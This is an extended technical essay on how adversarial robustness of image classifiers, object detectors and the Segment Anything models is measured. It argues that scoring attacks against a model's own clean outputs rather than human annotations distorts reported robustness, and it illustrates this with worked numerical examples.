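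The choice matters more for models that resist attacks. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues write in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* that current robust training often produces models that are "both robust and inaccurate" on numerous samples, which gives a false sense of safety. They instead trained models to be robust only where they are accurate, and let them abstain when a prediction was not robust. On CIFAR-10, at a very small budget of 1/255, combining such models with existing ones raised one model's robust accuracy from 26.2% to 87.8% and its clean accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%. Training can therefore reduce stable errors, but a tester who measured only S would mistake the loss of a stable error for a loss of robustness.

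### One attack instead of the worst case

The rule that S is at least R holds for the worst case over all allowed perturbations. It can fail when a tester applies a single perturbation to each image, such as one particular attack or a fixed amount of fog. Write S₁ for the share of predictions that stay the same and R₁ for the share that are right on the perturbed image. Both include predictions that were right and stayed right. Apart from those, S₁ includes wrong predictions that stayed the same, while R₁ includes wrong predictions that became right. Therefore

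S₁ − R₁ = P(wrong and unchanged) − P(wrong, then right),

which is negative if the perturbation corrects more errors than it leaves in place.

A hypothetical filter brightens 1,000 night-time images, 800 of which the model classified correctly without it. Of those 800 predictions, 740 stay right. Of the 200 wrong ones, 90 become right, 50 stay the same, and 60 change to another wrong class. The model is now right on 830 images, so R₁ is 83%, but only 790 predictions are unchanged, so S₁ is 79%. Judged by S₁, the filter seems to have made the model worse, although it raised accuracy from 80% to 83%.

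Tao and colleagues report a much more extreme case. They trained a ResNet-18, another standard network, on data with 90% noisy labels. It got only 9.8% of the clean test images right, but 100.0% when the images had perturbations designed to help it. Only the predictions that were already right stayed the same, so S₁ was 9.8% and R₁ was 100.0%. The researchers see this as a security risk, because someone could alter the signs along a vehicle's official test route so that a bad model passes. Comparing the model's predictions on the altered scenes with its predictions on clean recordings would reveal that most had changed, but an evaluator unaware of the tampering would probably have no clean recordings.

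A tester can get a firmer result from a single perturbation in two ways. With labels, the tester can count an image as a success only if the prediction is right both before and after. This score can't exceed S₁, and the difference is the share of images whose predictions were wrong and didn't change. A tester who has labels only for an earlier measurement of clean accuracy can still bound R₁. Accuracy changes only where predictions change, so R₁ differs from A by at most 1 − S₁. If light fog changes 3% of the predictions, accuracy can rise or fall by at most three points. In the filter example, where 21% of the predictions changed, R₁ could be anywhere from 59% to 100%.

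Even in a worst-case test, a real attack gives only upper bounds on S and R. If researchers test stability with a strong attack and robust accuracy with a weak one, the measured S can be lower than the measured R, even though the true S can't be lower than the true R.

### Which images count

Published robustness scores for image classifiers mostly avoid the problem of stable errors because they use dataset labels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the main public leaderboard, uses the corrupted-instance definition and computes robust accuracy over all test images, so images the model misclassified before any attack count as failures. It also lists each model's clean accuracy, so readers can work out retention.

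Croce and colleagues use fixed attack budgets, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, taken from the literature and meant to be small enough to preserve the true label. They run AutoAttack and treat the resulting robust accuracy as an upper bound. One model's robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when the researchers repeated one of AutoAttack's four attacks from 30 random starting points. Using labels as the reference does not correct such an overestimate, because it does not make the attack stronger.

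For corruptions such as blur, the score is accuracy on the corrupted images, averaged over all corruption types and severities. A prediction that was wrong on the clean image but is correct on the blurred one counts as a success, so a model's corruption accuracy can be higher than the share of its clean predictions that stay the same under corruption.

Other studies leave out the images that a model gets wrong. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tracked a projected gradient descent attack over 20 steps on three small networks trained to recognize clothing. One measure was the step at which the prediction first differs from the true label. This measure is not useful for images that the network misclassified before the attack, and Durgule warns that such images could distort the statistics with "trivially stable" behavior. The step-by-step analysis therefore uses 3,000 initially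 correct images per network. Robust accuracy still covers all 10,000 test images.

The study reports both clean and robust accuracy, which is enough to calculate retention and the range in which stability must lie. S can't be lower than R or exceed it by more than the error rate, so it lies between R and R + 1 − A. The table shows both results for the two networks trained on attacked images, tested at a budget of 0.1. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

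| Budget used in training | A | R | R/A | Possible S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 84.8% | 72.98–86.96% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 89.1% | 75.26–90.83% |

The second network leads by 2.3 points in robust accuracy and 4.3 points in retention. Its lead in retention is larger partly because it got fewer clean images right, and retention leaves out those additional errors. The ranges for S overlap almost completely, so a pseudo-label test could have ranked the networks either way.

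Filtering is appropriate for measuring what the attack did, because it removes errors that the attack didn't cause. It is risky for comparing models, since each model then gets its own test set. In the invented comparison, model 1's retention covers 900 images and model 2's covers 600. Suppose the 600 are all among the 900. Model 1's retention on those 600 could be as high as 100%, if they are the easiest images, or as low as 55%, if it is stable on only 330 of them. Model 2's is 80%, so model 1 could be ahead on the shared images even though the separate figures of 70% and 80% put model 2 ahead. A fair comparison of retention has to use the images that both models get right. If a study reports separate figures, it needs to give A with each of them, so that readers can multiply retention by A to recover R.

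## Object detection scored against the detector's own boxes

A classifier gives one answer per image, so a test on 1,000 images has 1,000 answers to check regardless of the reference. A detector can return any number of boxes, so the reference also determines how many objects the test contains. If the reference is the detector's own output, the test leaves out any person the detector missed and includes any shadow it labeled as a person.

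### How the convention spread

Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes as the reference partly because they needed to know where to put their patch. They ran YOLOv2, a fast general-purpose detector, on the pedestrian photographs of the Inria Person dataset, pasted the patch at a fixed position on every person it found, and ran the detector again. They then scored the second run against the boxes from the first. To report a single recall figure, they set the confidence threshold at 0.4, the point where the clean precision-recall curve crosses the diagonal. The patch that cut recall to 26.46% was designed to lower the detector's objectness score. A patch designed to lower only the probability of the class "person" left recall at 77.58%, not far below the 87.14% of the random-noise control.

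They presented these figures to show how many of a surveillance system's alarms the patch would prevent. The detector's own boxes are a sensible reference for that, because the patch cannot prevent an alarm for a person the detector already misses. But they are not a good reference for measuring how many people the camera would miss.

Later papers followed Thys and colleagues in treating each detector's clean boxes as the ground truth, which puts the clean mAP at 100%. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) used this method to test patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog, on six detectors. *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used it for a patch that stays effective on creased clothing. *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose patch still works when partly covered, added a cutoff so that only clean boxes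 with a confidence above 0.5 count as real people. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also explicitly assumes a clean mAP of 100%.

Other papers score patches differently. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) compares predictions with ground-truth boxes and reports separate rates for people or objects that disappear, boxes that match nothing, and boxes with the wrong class. *Eigenpatches* (2023) uses newly generated "ground truth" boxes for Inria, but the detector's clean mAP against them is only about 0.73, so they can't simply be everything the tested detector found. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) places patches on the annotated people in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs,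 and scores the detector against the same annotations.

| Work | Year | Boxes used for scoring | Score without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 2019 | YOLOv2's own | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2021 | Each detector's own | 100% |
| *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* | 2022 | Ground truth | Depends on the detector |
| *Eigenpatches* | 2023 | Newly generated | About 73% |
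| Guesmi and colleagues | 2023 | Each detector's own | 100% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2024 | Each detector's own, above 0.5 confidence | About 100% |
| Bayer and colleagues | 2026 | COCO annotations | 59% |
| Yan and colleagues | 2026 | Each detector's own | 100% |

Hu and colleagues describe their reference ambiguously. In one place they say that all clean detections are the ground truth, which would make false detections count as people. They also write that they replaced each annotated box with the detector output that overlaps it most. Under that procedure, annotators decide which people are in the reference, and the detector decides only where their boxes lie. A false detection would replace no annotation, so it would be left out of the reference and count as an error even on clean images.

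Their reason for adjusting the boxes is fair. Detectors differ in how tightly they draw a box, and a patch should get no credit for a disagreement between the detector and the annotator about where a coat ends. In the earlier pedestrian example, the human box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the clean prediction is 10 pixels too far to the right, with an IoU of 0.6. If a patch pushes the prediction another 5 pixels to the right, its IoU with the human box falls to 2,500/5,500, or 0.45, and the person counts as missed. Its IoU with the clean prediction is 3,500/4,500, or 0.78, so the person still counts as found when the clean prediction is the reference. The opposite can happen if the prediction jumps from 10 pixels too far right to 10 pixels too far left. It still matches the human box, with an IoU of 0.6, but its IoU with the clean prediction is only 0.33.

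Scores under the convention also vary considerably between laboratories. For the patch of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2 and Inria, Hu and colleagues report an mAP of 2.13%, Yan and colleagues 5.66% and Cheng and colleagues 18.55%. With a patch of random noise, the mAP is 75.03% in Hu's table and 96.23% in Cheng's. Patch size and other settings may explain part of the variation, but Cheng's cutoff probably contributes, since it keeps only people detected with fairly high confidence.

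Some of the comparisons may mix scores computed against different reference boxes. Yan's scores for the older patch on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 match, to two decimals, those in *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on patches that transfer between detectors. The scores for YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN also match Hu's to two decimals. This suggests that Yan and colleagues took the figures from the earlier tables. Copying a baseline is harmless when everyone uses the same annotations, but here each laboratory generates its own reference boxes.

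### One attack, two scores

Suppose a set of images shows 100 people. A detector finds 70 of them and also draws 10 false boxes. After an attack, 40 of the true boxes and 8 of the false ones remain, and no new boxes appear.

| | Against its own 80 boxes | Against the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | 80/80 = 100% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Recall after the attack | 48/80 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
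| Drop in recall | 40 points | 30 points |
| Precision before the attack | 80/80 = 100% | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| Precision after the attack | 48/48 = 100% | 40/48 = 83% |

Scoring against the detector's own boxes makes both the detector and the attack look stronger. Under attack, the detector appears to find 60% of the people when it really finds 40%, and the attack appears to lower recall by 40 points when it really lowers it by 30. An author who wants to show a strong attack and a vendor who wants to show a robust detector could both prefer to score this way.

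The effect is easiest to see when the detector draws no false boxes. Let r be the share of people it finds on clean images and k the share of those it still finds under attack. Measured against its own clean boxes, its recall under attack is k, a drop of 1 − k. Measured against the ground truth, its recall is rk, a drop of r(1 − k). Scoring against its own boxes therefore inflates both the surviving recall and the apparent damage by a factor of 1/r. This factor is 1.05 for a detector that finds 95% of people, which hardly matters, but 2 for one that finds half of them.

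False boxes can raise or lower the score. In the example, the detector keeps 40 of the 70 people it found, or 57%, but it scores 60% because its false boxes survive the attack more often than its true ones. If a filter removed all 10 false boxes and kept the 70 true ones, the detector would be strictly better, with the same recall and perfect precision, but its recall scored against its original boxes would fall from 100% to 87.5%.

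The detector also gets no credit for finding people it missed on the clean images. Suppose the attacked images cause it to find 5 of those 30 people. Its true recall rises from 40% to 45%. Against its own boxes, recall stays at 60% and precision falls from 100% to 48/53, or 91%, because the reference has no boxes for those 5 people and the test counts them as false alarms.

No published study seems to score the same patches on the same images against both references, so the size of the gap for real detectors is unknown. A study using Inria would need no new annotation, because the dataset already has human boxes for its 288 test images, which Hu and colleagues replaced. The lack of labels is a good reason to use the detector's own boxes on new footage, but it doesn't explain why so many papers use them on a labeled dataset.

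### Who gets into the test

A detector attaches a confidence to each box it predicts on the clean image, so the tester has to choose a cutoff for which boxes count as reference objects. With a cutoff of 0.5, as in Cheng and colleagues' test, a person detected with a confidence of 0.49 is not counted.

The choice of reference cutoff can greatly change the measured recall. In a hypothetical scene with ten people, the detector finds eight on the clean image, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. An attack lowers each confidence by 0.30, and the system raises an alarm at 0.5 or more. With a reference cutoff of 0.5, the test includes six people and the system still raises an alarm for three of them, so recall is 50%. With a cutoff of 0.8, the test includes only the three people detected with the highest confidence, and the system still raises an alarm for all of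 them, so recall is 100%. The detector's outputs are the same in both cases, and the system raises an alarm for three of the ten people.

AP on clean images is about 100% however many people fall below the cutoff, so it can't be used to tell whether the cutoff removed anyone. AP ranks boxes by confidence, and on a clean image every reference box ranks above the boxes that fell below the cutoff. Those extra boxes don't lower AP because the detector has already matched every reference object before they appear in the ranking. When an attack changes the confidences, a correct box that was below the cutoff can move ahead of a reference box, where it counts as a false alarm and lowers AP.

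The detector's boxes on the clean images usually also determine who wears the patch. Thys and colleagues pasted patches onto the people the detector had found, and Huang and colleagues do the same while optimizing a patch, so the people it missed never carry one. On a street, a person who puts on a shirt printed with a patch doesn't know whether the camera had detected them before. The patch might even cause the detector to find someone it would otherwise have missed, and a test that patches only detected people can't reveal this.

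Bayer and colleagues avoid that restriction by giving each annotated person in the evaluation images a 50% chance of carrying a patch, whether or not the detector had found that person. They also place patches at random positions in some images to test whether a patch on its own distracts the detector. A fixed random seed keeps the positions the same for every patch, so two evaluations differ only in what the patches look like.

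When several detectors are each scored against their own clean boxes, they are also scored on different sets of people. According to Hu and colleagues, the boxes around people in Inria cover from 0.2% to 44.8% of the image. A small, fast detector that misses distant people is scored mostly on large, near ones, who are probably easier to detect under attack. Suppose one detector finds 50 of 100 people and still finds 40 under attack, while another finds 90 and still finds 60. The first scores 80% against its own boxes and the second 67%, although the second detects 20 more people under attack. Patch size can also differ between detectors. If the tester scales each patch to the detected box, a detector that draws loose boxes is tested with larger patches.

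### How much of the loss comes from the pattern

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the entire shortfall from the clean score of 100% to their patch when they report its attack success rate. The patch left YOLOv3-tiny with an mAP of 6.54%, so they give its success rate as 93.46%.

Patches that aren't designed to fool a detector also lower this score. Hu and colleagues tested plain grey, plain white and random patches on six detectors, and the mAP against the detectors' own boxes fell to between 59.66% and 78.91%. On YOLOv3-tiny, a grey patch lowered it to 67.52%, which the same arithmetic would count as a success rate of about 32%. Most of that loss presumably comes from covering part of the person.

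Comparing patches with a plain grey control changes how effective some of them appear. UPC, an earlier camouflage pattern in Hu's comparison, was optimized against Faster R-CNN. It reduced that detector's mAP from 100% to 61.87%, but plain grey did about the same, reducing it to 61.54%. The patch that Hu and colleagues made for the same detector reduced mAP to 42.47%, so its pattern accounts for about 19 of the 58 points lost.

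Human labels don't remove the effect of covering, but they make it harder to forget, because the clean score is visibly imperfect to begin with. Bayer and colleagues measured a clean AP of 0.59 for YOLOv10, a newer detector, and 0.52 when they replaced the patches with plain grey ones. They count an attack's effect from 0.52. In their simplest experiment the optimized patches reduced AP by a further 0.10 on average, so plain grey caused roughly two fifths of the total loss. (Their AP averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes it lower than the scores at 0.5 in the other papers.)

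### Separating the patch's misses from the detector's

In a physical test, the tester can't paste a patch onto an existing photograph, so they have to film a baseline to learn what the detector would have missed anyway. Guesmi and colleagues printed their patch on a T-shirt and filmed a participant moving about three meters from the camera. He sometimes covered the patch with his hand to provide the baseline. The researchers then marked each frame by whether the patch was visible and whether the detector found him.

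They attribute 92.01% of the misses to their patch and 7.99% to poor detector performance. They attribute 57.22% of misses to the patch by Hu and colleagues. Using frames of the same person in the same place to estimate ordinary failures is the right idea, but the calculation they describe can't show what caused a miss. It gives the share of misses that occurred while the patch was visible, which depends on how long the participant left it uncovered.

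In a hypothetical test of 1,000 frames, the patch is visible in 900 and hidden in 100, and the detector misses the person in 30% of each group. The patch has no effect, but 270 of the 300 misses occur while it is visible, so this method would attribute 90% of the misses to the patch. The relevant comparison is between the miss rates with the patch visible and with it hidden, which are both 30% here.

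The published rates may contain that comparison. Guesmi and colleagues describe another figure, 8.33%, as cases where the detector found the person while the patch was visible. This figure and the 92.01% add up to about 100%, which suggests that both are shares of the visible-patch frames. If so, the other two rates describe the hidden-patch frames, and the detector missed the person in 40.33% of those. The patch would then have raised the miss rate by about 52 percentage points. For the patch by Hu and colleagues, the corresponding figures are 57.22% and 56.67%, so that patch would have had almost no effect. The paper's wording supports both readings, which imply very different things about how reliable the detector was without a patch.

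Cheng and colleagues also filmed people wearing printed patches. They count a frame as a successful attack if the detector's confidence or the IoU falls below 0.5, even if the detector would have failed without the patch. Their physical results include no plain patch, but a weak patch can sometimes serve as a control. At 4.5 meters, the detector found the person in every frame with the patch of Thys and colleagues. The new patch succeeded in 83.33% of frames at the same distance, and ordinary misses are unlikely to explain that. At 3 meters, even the least effective patch succeeded in 46.29% of frames. Without a control at that distance, the results don't show how many of those failures would have happened anyway.

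### When the number of detections stays up

A still simpler measure counts the boxes before and after the attack. It needs neither human labels nor any matching, and a running system can track it. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, tested whether the count falls along with accuracy. They define the Quality Corruption Index as

QCI = relative loss of mAP (%) − reduction in the number of detections (%).

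The index is near zero if a detector loses accuracy and boxes at the same rate. It is large and positive if the boxes remain but most are wrong. The mAP in the formula comes from COCO's annotations, so the index requires labels.

They attacked four detectors built from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, and several conventional detectors for comparison. The attack used 10 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 on 1,000 images. YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional detector, lost 99.6% of its detections and 95.9% of its mAP, for an index of −3.7. EMS-YOLO, one of the spiking detectors, lost only 29.0% of its detections, but its mAP fell 92.0%, from 0.528 to 0.042, for an index of +63.0. In one image, it drew five correct boxes before the attack and five boxes afterward that weren't on any object.

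A test that compared box positions with the detector's own clean boxes would have caught that image, because the five new boxes lie on empty parts of the scene and would match none of the clean ones. A test that only counted boxes would have shown no change. We also can't say that the detector "kept" 71% of its detections, since new false boxes may have replaced many of the old ones. Cheng and colleagues mention a milder version of the problem as a limitation of their patch, which sometimes leads a detector to draw a person box in the wrong place. Their success rate includes such frames, even though the patch has not made the person invisible.

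For EMS-YOLO, the detection count even makes the detector look more robust to a larger perturbation. At a budget of 2/255, the detector lost 75.4% of its detections and 59.1% of its mAP. At 8/255, it lost fewer detections but far more mAP.

The finding has narrow support so far, since EMS-YOLO was the only one of the four spiking detectors to behave this way, and none of the conventional detectors did. It also depends on the attack. When Kang and Baek increased the number of steps from 10 to 100, the index for EMS-YOLO dropped from +63.0 to +5.6. A stronger attack with an adaptive step size removed 89.0% of the detections and brought the index to +0.4. The two parts of the index also cover different boxes, since the count includes only those with a confidence of at least 0.25, while mAP includes those down to 0.001. This difference may matter for small values of the index, but it can't explain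 how a detector that still produces most of its original number of confident boxes ends up with an mAP of 0.042.

The count is also misleading about defenses. Kang and Baek passed the attacked images through ten filters meant to remove the perturbation. The share of detections EMS-YOLO lost rose from 31.5% to between 58% and 75%, so by the count every filter made things worse. But JPEG compression, the best filter by mAP, raised mAP to 0.249, which is about six times its value under the unfiltered attack but still less than half the clean score.

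## Segmentation scored against the model's own masks

A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to an object, so its answer can be partly right. The main case here is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta AI released in 2023 and which a series of papers has attacked. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how SAM takes an image and a prompt, such as a clicked point or a box around an object, and returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to that object. Because the mask has no class label, an attacker can only change which pixels SAM selects, not turn "dog" into "cat".

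### The clean mask as ground truth

*Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tries to make SAM's masks disappear. SAM computes a value for every pixel and includes the pixel in the mask if the value is positive. The attack pushes these values down toward −10, which is typical of the background, and ignores pixels that are already lower. *Attack-SAM* scores the attack by running SAM on the clean and the attacked image, with a random point as the prompt, and computing the IoU of the two masks. The average over many pairs is the mean IoU (mIoU). Without an attack the two masks are identical, so the score is 1.0 by definition.

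With a budget of 8/255, the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced the mIoU to 0.4807, and ten steps of projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.0487. With a simpler version of the loss, which also acted on pixels already below −10, the same two attacks reduced it to 0.4868 and 0.1639, respectively.

The clean mask is a reasonable reference for this goal, because the attack is meant to remove whatever SAM would have selected, and a random point has no annotation. The choice of reference also matters little when an attack succeeds completely, since an empty mask has an IoU of zero with any object. The score of 0.48 is harder to interpret, because SAM may have lost half of a correct mask, or it may have lost exactly the incorrect half of a bad one, leaving a perfect outline. If SAM produces the same mask before and after an attack, it scores 1.0 even if both masks leave out a truck's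 trailer.

Later papers kept the formula but described the clean mask in stronger terms. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) presents an attack that works wherever the user clicks within a chosen rectangle. The paper defines mIoU as the overlap between predicted and ground-truth masks, but the "ground truth mask" in its formula is SAM's own clean mask. Readers who skip the formula would probably assume that people had outlined the objects. On 200 images, with a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the mIoU of a small version of SAM to 1.52%, compared with 4.28% for the earlier attack, which was aimed at the center of the rectangle.

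*SAM Meets UAP* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the convention to classification research on single perturbations that work on any image. That research assumes that the predicted labels of clean images are correct and reports the fooling rate. Han and colleagues do the same for masks, using SAM's clean output as the ground truth, though a footnote adds that this is unnecessary if the true output is available. Their best perturbation reduced the mIoU on 100 unseen images to 15.01%, with a budget of 10/255. Assuming that clean predictions are correct is less plausible for masks than for labels, because a good classifier gets most labels exactly right, while even a good mask rarely matches an annotator's outline pixel for pixel.

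### Scoring SAM against annotations

Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, attacked SAM without using labels. SAM converts the image into an internal representation before it uses the prompt. The attack moves this representation as far as possible from that of the clean image, so one altered image works against many prompts. They did use labels to score the attack, measuring how well SAM's masks match annotations with and without it.

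The evaluation used 100 images from ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes. For each class in an image, the largest connected region was kept if it had at least 900 pixels, and the prompt was placed at the point farthest from the region's edge. This gave 589 mask-prompt pairs. The table shows the average IoU with the annotated masks.

| Budget | A perturbation made for each image | One perturbation for all images |
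|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.86% | 59.86% |
| 1/255 | 16.71% | 58.98% |
| 2/255 | 11.63% | 45.09% |
| 4/255 | 9.42% | 20.08% |
| 8/255 | 7.33% | 11.24% |

If SAM had been scored against its own masks, the first row would show 100%. Here SAM falls 40 points short of that before any attack, although some of the shortfall comes from unclear prompts rather than mistakes. The strongest attack lowered SAM's score by about 53 points. Assuming a clean score of 100% would have attributed a drop of about 93 points to the attack.

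Comparing masks with annotations is less informative if a paper omits the clean score. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (Lu, Yang and Wang, 2024) compares attacked masks with annotated ones, using several random clicks and box sizes per object. One of its measures is the share of masks whose IoU is below 50%, which was 43.89% for its attack on a small version of SAM. The main table has no row for clean images, so it doesn't show how many of those masks were below 50% before the attack.

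### When SAM also made the annotations

Shen and Han both took their test images from SA-1B, a dataset of 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks released with SAM. The dataset's masks would not have been an independent reference, because SAM generated all of them automatically, according to Meta AI's *SA-1B Dataset* (2023).

Mintun and colleagues built up to this in three stages, retraining SAM repeatedly along the way. First, professional annotators used a SAM-powered tool to click on objects and correct the resulting masks, which produced 4.3 million masks. Next, the researchers filled in masks that an automatic system had predicted with high confidence, and annotators added the objects it had missed, which produced another 5.9 million. In the final stage, SAM generated all the masks from a grid of 32 × 32 point prompts on each image. A filter kept a mask if SAM's estimate of the mask's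 IoU was high and the mask barely changed when the threshold for including a pixel moved slightly. Duplicates were then removed. SA-1B contains only masks from this final stage.

To check the masks' quality, the researchers asked professional annotators to correct all the masks in 500 images, about 50,000 masks. For 94% of them, the IoU between the original and corrected versions was above 90%. Earlier studies had found an IoU of 85–91% between different annotators, so SAM's masks seem very good. But the annotators started with SAM's outlines and edited them with SAM's tool, so they may have accepted edges they would have drawn differently from scratch. The comparison also covers only masks that SAM produced, so it does not measure how many objects SAM missed.

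Testing SAM on these masks brings back much of the original problem. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, used 11,186 images from SA-1B and 200 annotated street images from KITTI, a driving dataset. SAM's clean mIoU was 0.954 on SA-1B and 0.782 on KITTI. The researchers treat SA-1B as familiar to SAM and KITTI as unfamiliar, and familiarity could explain part of the gap. But an earlier version of SAM drew the SA-1B masks, and Meta AI then trained the released version on them. The 0.954 therefore largely measures how well SAM reproduces its predecessor's masks. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to outline objects in SA-1B images without SAM's help.

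The filter probably affects robustness scores too. SA-1B is less likely to include an object's mask if SAM's confidence in it was low, just as a confidence cutoff removes people detected with low confidence from a detection test. The remaining objects are likely to be easier to segment, and perhaps harder to attack.

### References for SAM 2 and SAM 3

Meta AI took some precautions with its next model, SAM 2, which follows objects through video. According to *SAM 2* (2024), the training data includes masks that the model generated itself. For the validation and test sets, the team went back to having people annotate frames with help from the original SAM, to reduce bias in favor of SAM 2. Those masks still aren't independent of the SAM family, but people reviewed them and the tested model did not produce them.

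The clean scores reported for three recent attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3 are all below 100%. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2025) compares SAM 2's masks with the ground truth of three video datasets. Clean mIoU averaged above 76% across video and image tests. With point prompts and one perturbation for all frames at a budget of 10/255, the smallest model's mIoU on video fell to an average of 37.72%. The paper cites *Attack-SAM* as a precedent for using mIoU but defines it against ground-truth masks, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

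SAM 3 accepts a noun phrase as a prompt and segments every matching object. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that their attack reduced the average video mIoU of SAM 3 and two variants from 70.24% to 4.61% with text prompts. The reference can't have been the models' own clean masks, because the clean score would then have been 100%. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed their attack to reduce agreement with the clean prediction, but they score it against the annotations of five datasets, where the average mask AP fell from 59.43% to 18.73%.

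### What agreement implies about true IoU

Suppose a tester knows how closely a model's attacked masks agree with its clean masks, and also knows from annotations how accurate the clean masks are. These two numbers limit the accuracy of the attacked masks if the error measure is a distance. A distance d is never negative, is zero only between identical outputs, and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Write M for the clean mask, M′ for the attacked mask and T for the true mask. Then

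d(M′, T) ≤ d(M′, M) + d(M, T).

The inequality also holds for the other two routes, from M to T through M′ and from M′ to M through T. Rearranging those gives a lower limit on the error:

|d(M′, M) − d(M, T)| ≤ d(M′, T).

This applies to IoU because 1 − IoU is a distance. If we put all the pixels of an image in random order, each mask has a first pixel in that order. For two masks, the first pixel from their combined area is equally likely to be any pixel in that area. The masks share a first pixel exactly when this pixel lies in their overlap, which happens with probability IoU, so their first pixels differ with probability 1 − IoU. If the first pixels of M′ and T differ, the first pixel of M must differ from at least one of them, so 1 − IoU(M′, T) is at most (1 − IoU(M′, M)) + (1 − IoU(M, T)).

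Now let s be the IoU of the attacked and clean masks, a the IoU of the clean mask with the truth, and r the IoU of the attacked mask with the truth. The limits become

s + a − 1 ≤ r ≤ 1 − |s − a|,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. For s = 0.8 and a = 0.6, the attacked mask's true IoU lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

Both limits can be reached. In one example, a clean mask of 100 pixels covers a 60-pixel pedestrian and 40 pixels of road, so its true IoU is 0.6. The attack removes 20 pixels, which makes s 0.8. If all 20 belonged to the pedestrian, the attacked mask has 40 correct and 40 incorrect pixels, and its true IoU falls to 40/100, or 0.4. If all 20 were road, its true IoU rises to 60/80, or 0.75. The upper limit, 0.8, is reached when a clean mask of 80 pixels covers 60 pixels of an 80-pixel pedestrian and the attack adds the 20 missing pedestrian pixels. The attacked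 mask's IoU is then 0.8 with both the clean mask and the truth.

The limits also hold for mean IoU if all three averages cover the same masks, but they are often too wide to be useful. When the lower limit is above zero, they differ by twice the smaller of the two errors, 1 − s and 1 − a. *Attack-SAM* reports a one-step result of 0.48. If the clean IoU of those masks was 0.60, roughly what Croce and Hein measured on other images, the true IoU under attack could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.88. If s and a were both 0.95, the true IoU would be at least 0.90.

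The calculation works in the other direction as well. Croce and Hein's universal perturbation at 1/255 barely changed SAM's score, from 59.86% to 58.98%. The average IoU between SAM's clean and attacked masks could still have been as low as 19%, if the attack had replaced many masks with different ones of similar quality. Accuracy alone doesn't show stability. (The same inequality holds for endpoint error in optical flow.)

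### Measures that allow no such limits

The Dice score, another common measure of overlap, is twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their sizes. One minus Dice is not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, two masks that each cover a different single pixel have a Dice score of 0 with each other, but each has a score of 2/3 with a mask covering both pixels. One minus Dice is therefore 1 between the two single-pixel masks, which is more than the 1/3 + 1/3 obtained by going through the combined mask. For a single pair of masks, a Dice score D can be converted to an IoU of D/(2 − D), and one minus IoU is a distance.

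AP can't be repaired this way, because clean AP and AP against the model's own clean masks don't determine the true AP under attack. The earlier example of the shifted pedestrian box also works for rectangular masks. The clean mask has an IoU of 0.6 with the truth, and the attacked mask has an IoU of 0.78 with the clean mask but only 0.45 with the truth. At a threshold of 0.5, with no other objects or masks, the first two APs are both 100%, but the true AP under attack is 0%. If the attack had left the mask where it was, all three would have been 100%.

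The jump occurs because AP counts every IoU above the threshold as a full match. Averaging over several thresholds makes the jumps smaller, but AP is still not a distance. AP also depends on how the predictions are ranked by confidence, which an attack can change without changing any mask.

True AP can rise under a weak attack. In Wang's comparison, SAM 3's average mask AP rose from a clean 59.43% to 59.52% under a perturbation made with DarkSAM, an older attack. Such a small gain may well be chance, but scoring against SAM 3's own masks could not have shown any gain, because the clean score would already have been 100%.

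### One click, several correct masks

A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM handles this by predicting three masks, often a whole object, a part and a smaller part, each with an estimated IoU. Testers usually keep the mask with the highest estimate, and a small perturbation can change which mask that is.

Suppose the shirt covers 3,000 pixels and the whole person, including the shirt, covers 10,000. If SAM selects the shirt on the clean image and the person on the attacked one, the IoU of the two masks is 0.3. By that score, the attack seems to have done serious damage, although both masks are correct answers to the click. Han and colleagues found that even random noise reduced the agreement between SAM's masks to 86.97%. Some of that loss could come from similar switches between correct masks, which the score doesn't separate from real errors.

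Annotations can't always show whether a mask is wrong, because most datasets don't list every mask that a click could mean. Mintun and colleagues therefore call segmenting an object from a single point "ill-posed". When they tested SAM on pictures of people, its mIoU was about 55% with one click and 90% with three. Much of that improvement probably comes from making clear what the user wants, though extra clicks also help SAM correct real mistakes. Unclear prompts could also explain some of the 40 points missing from Croce and Hein's clean score.

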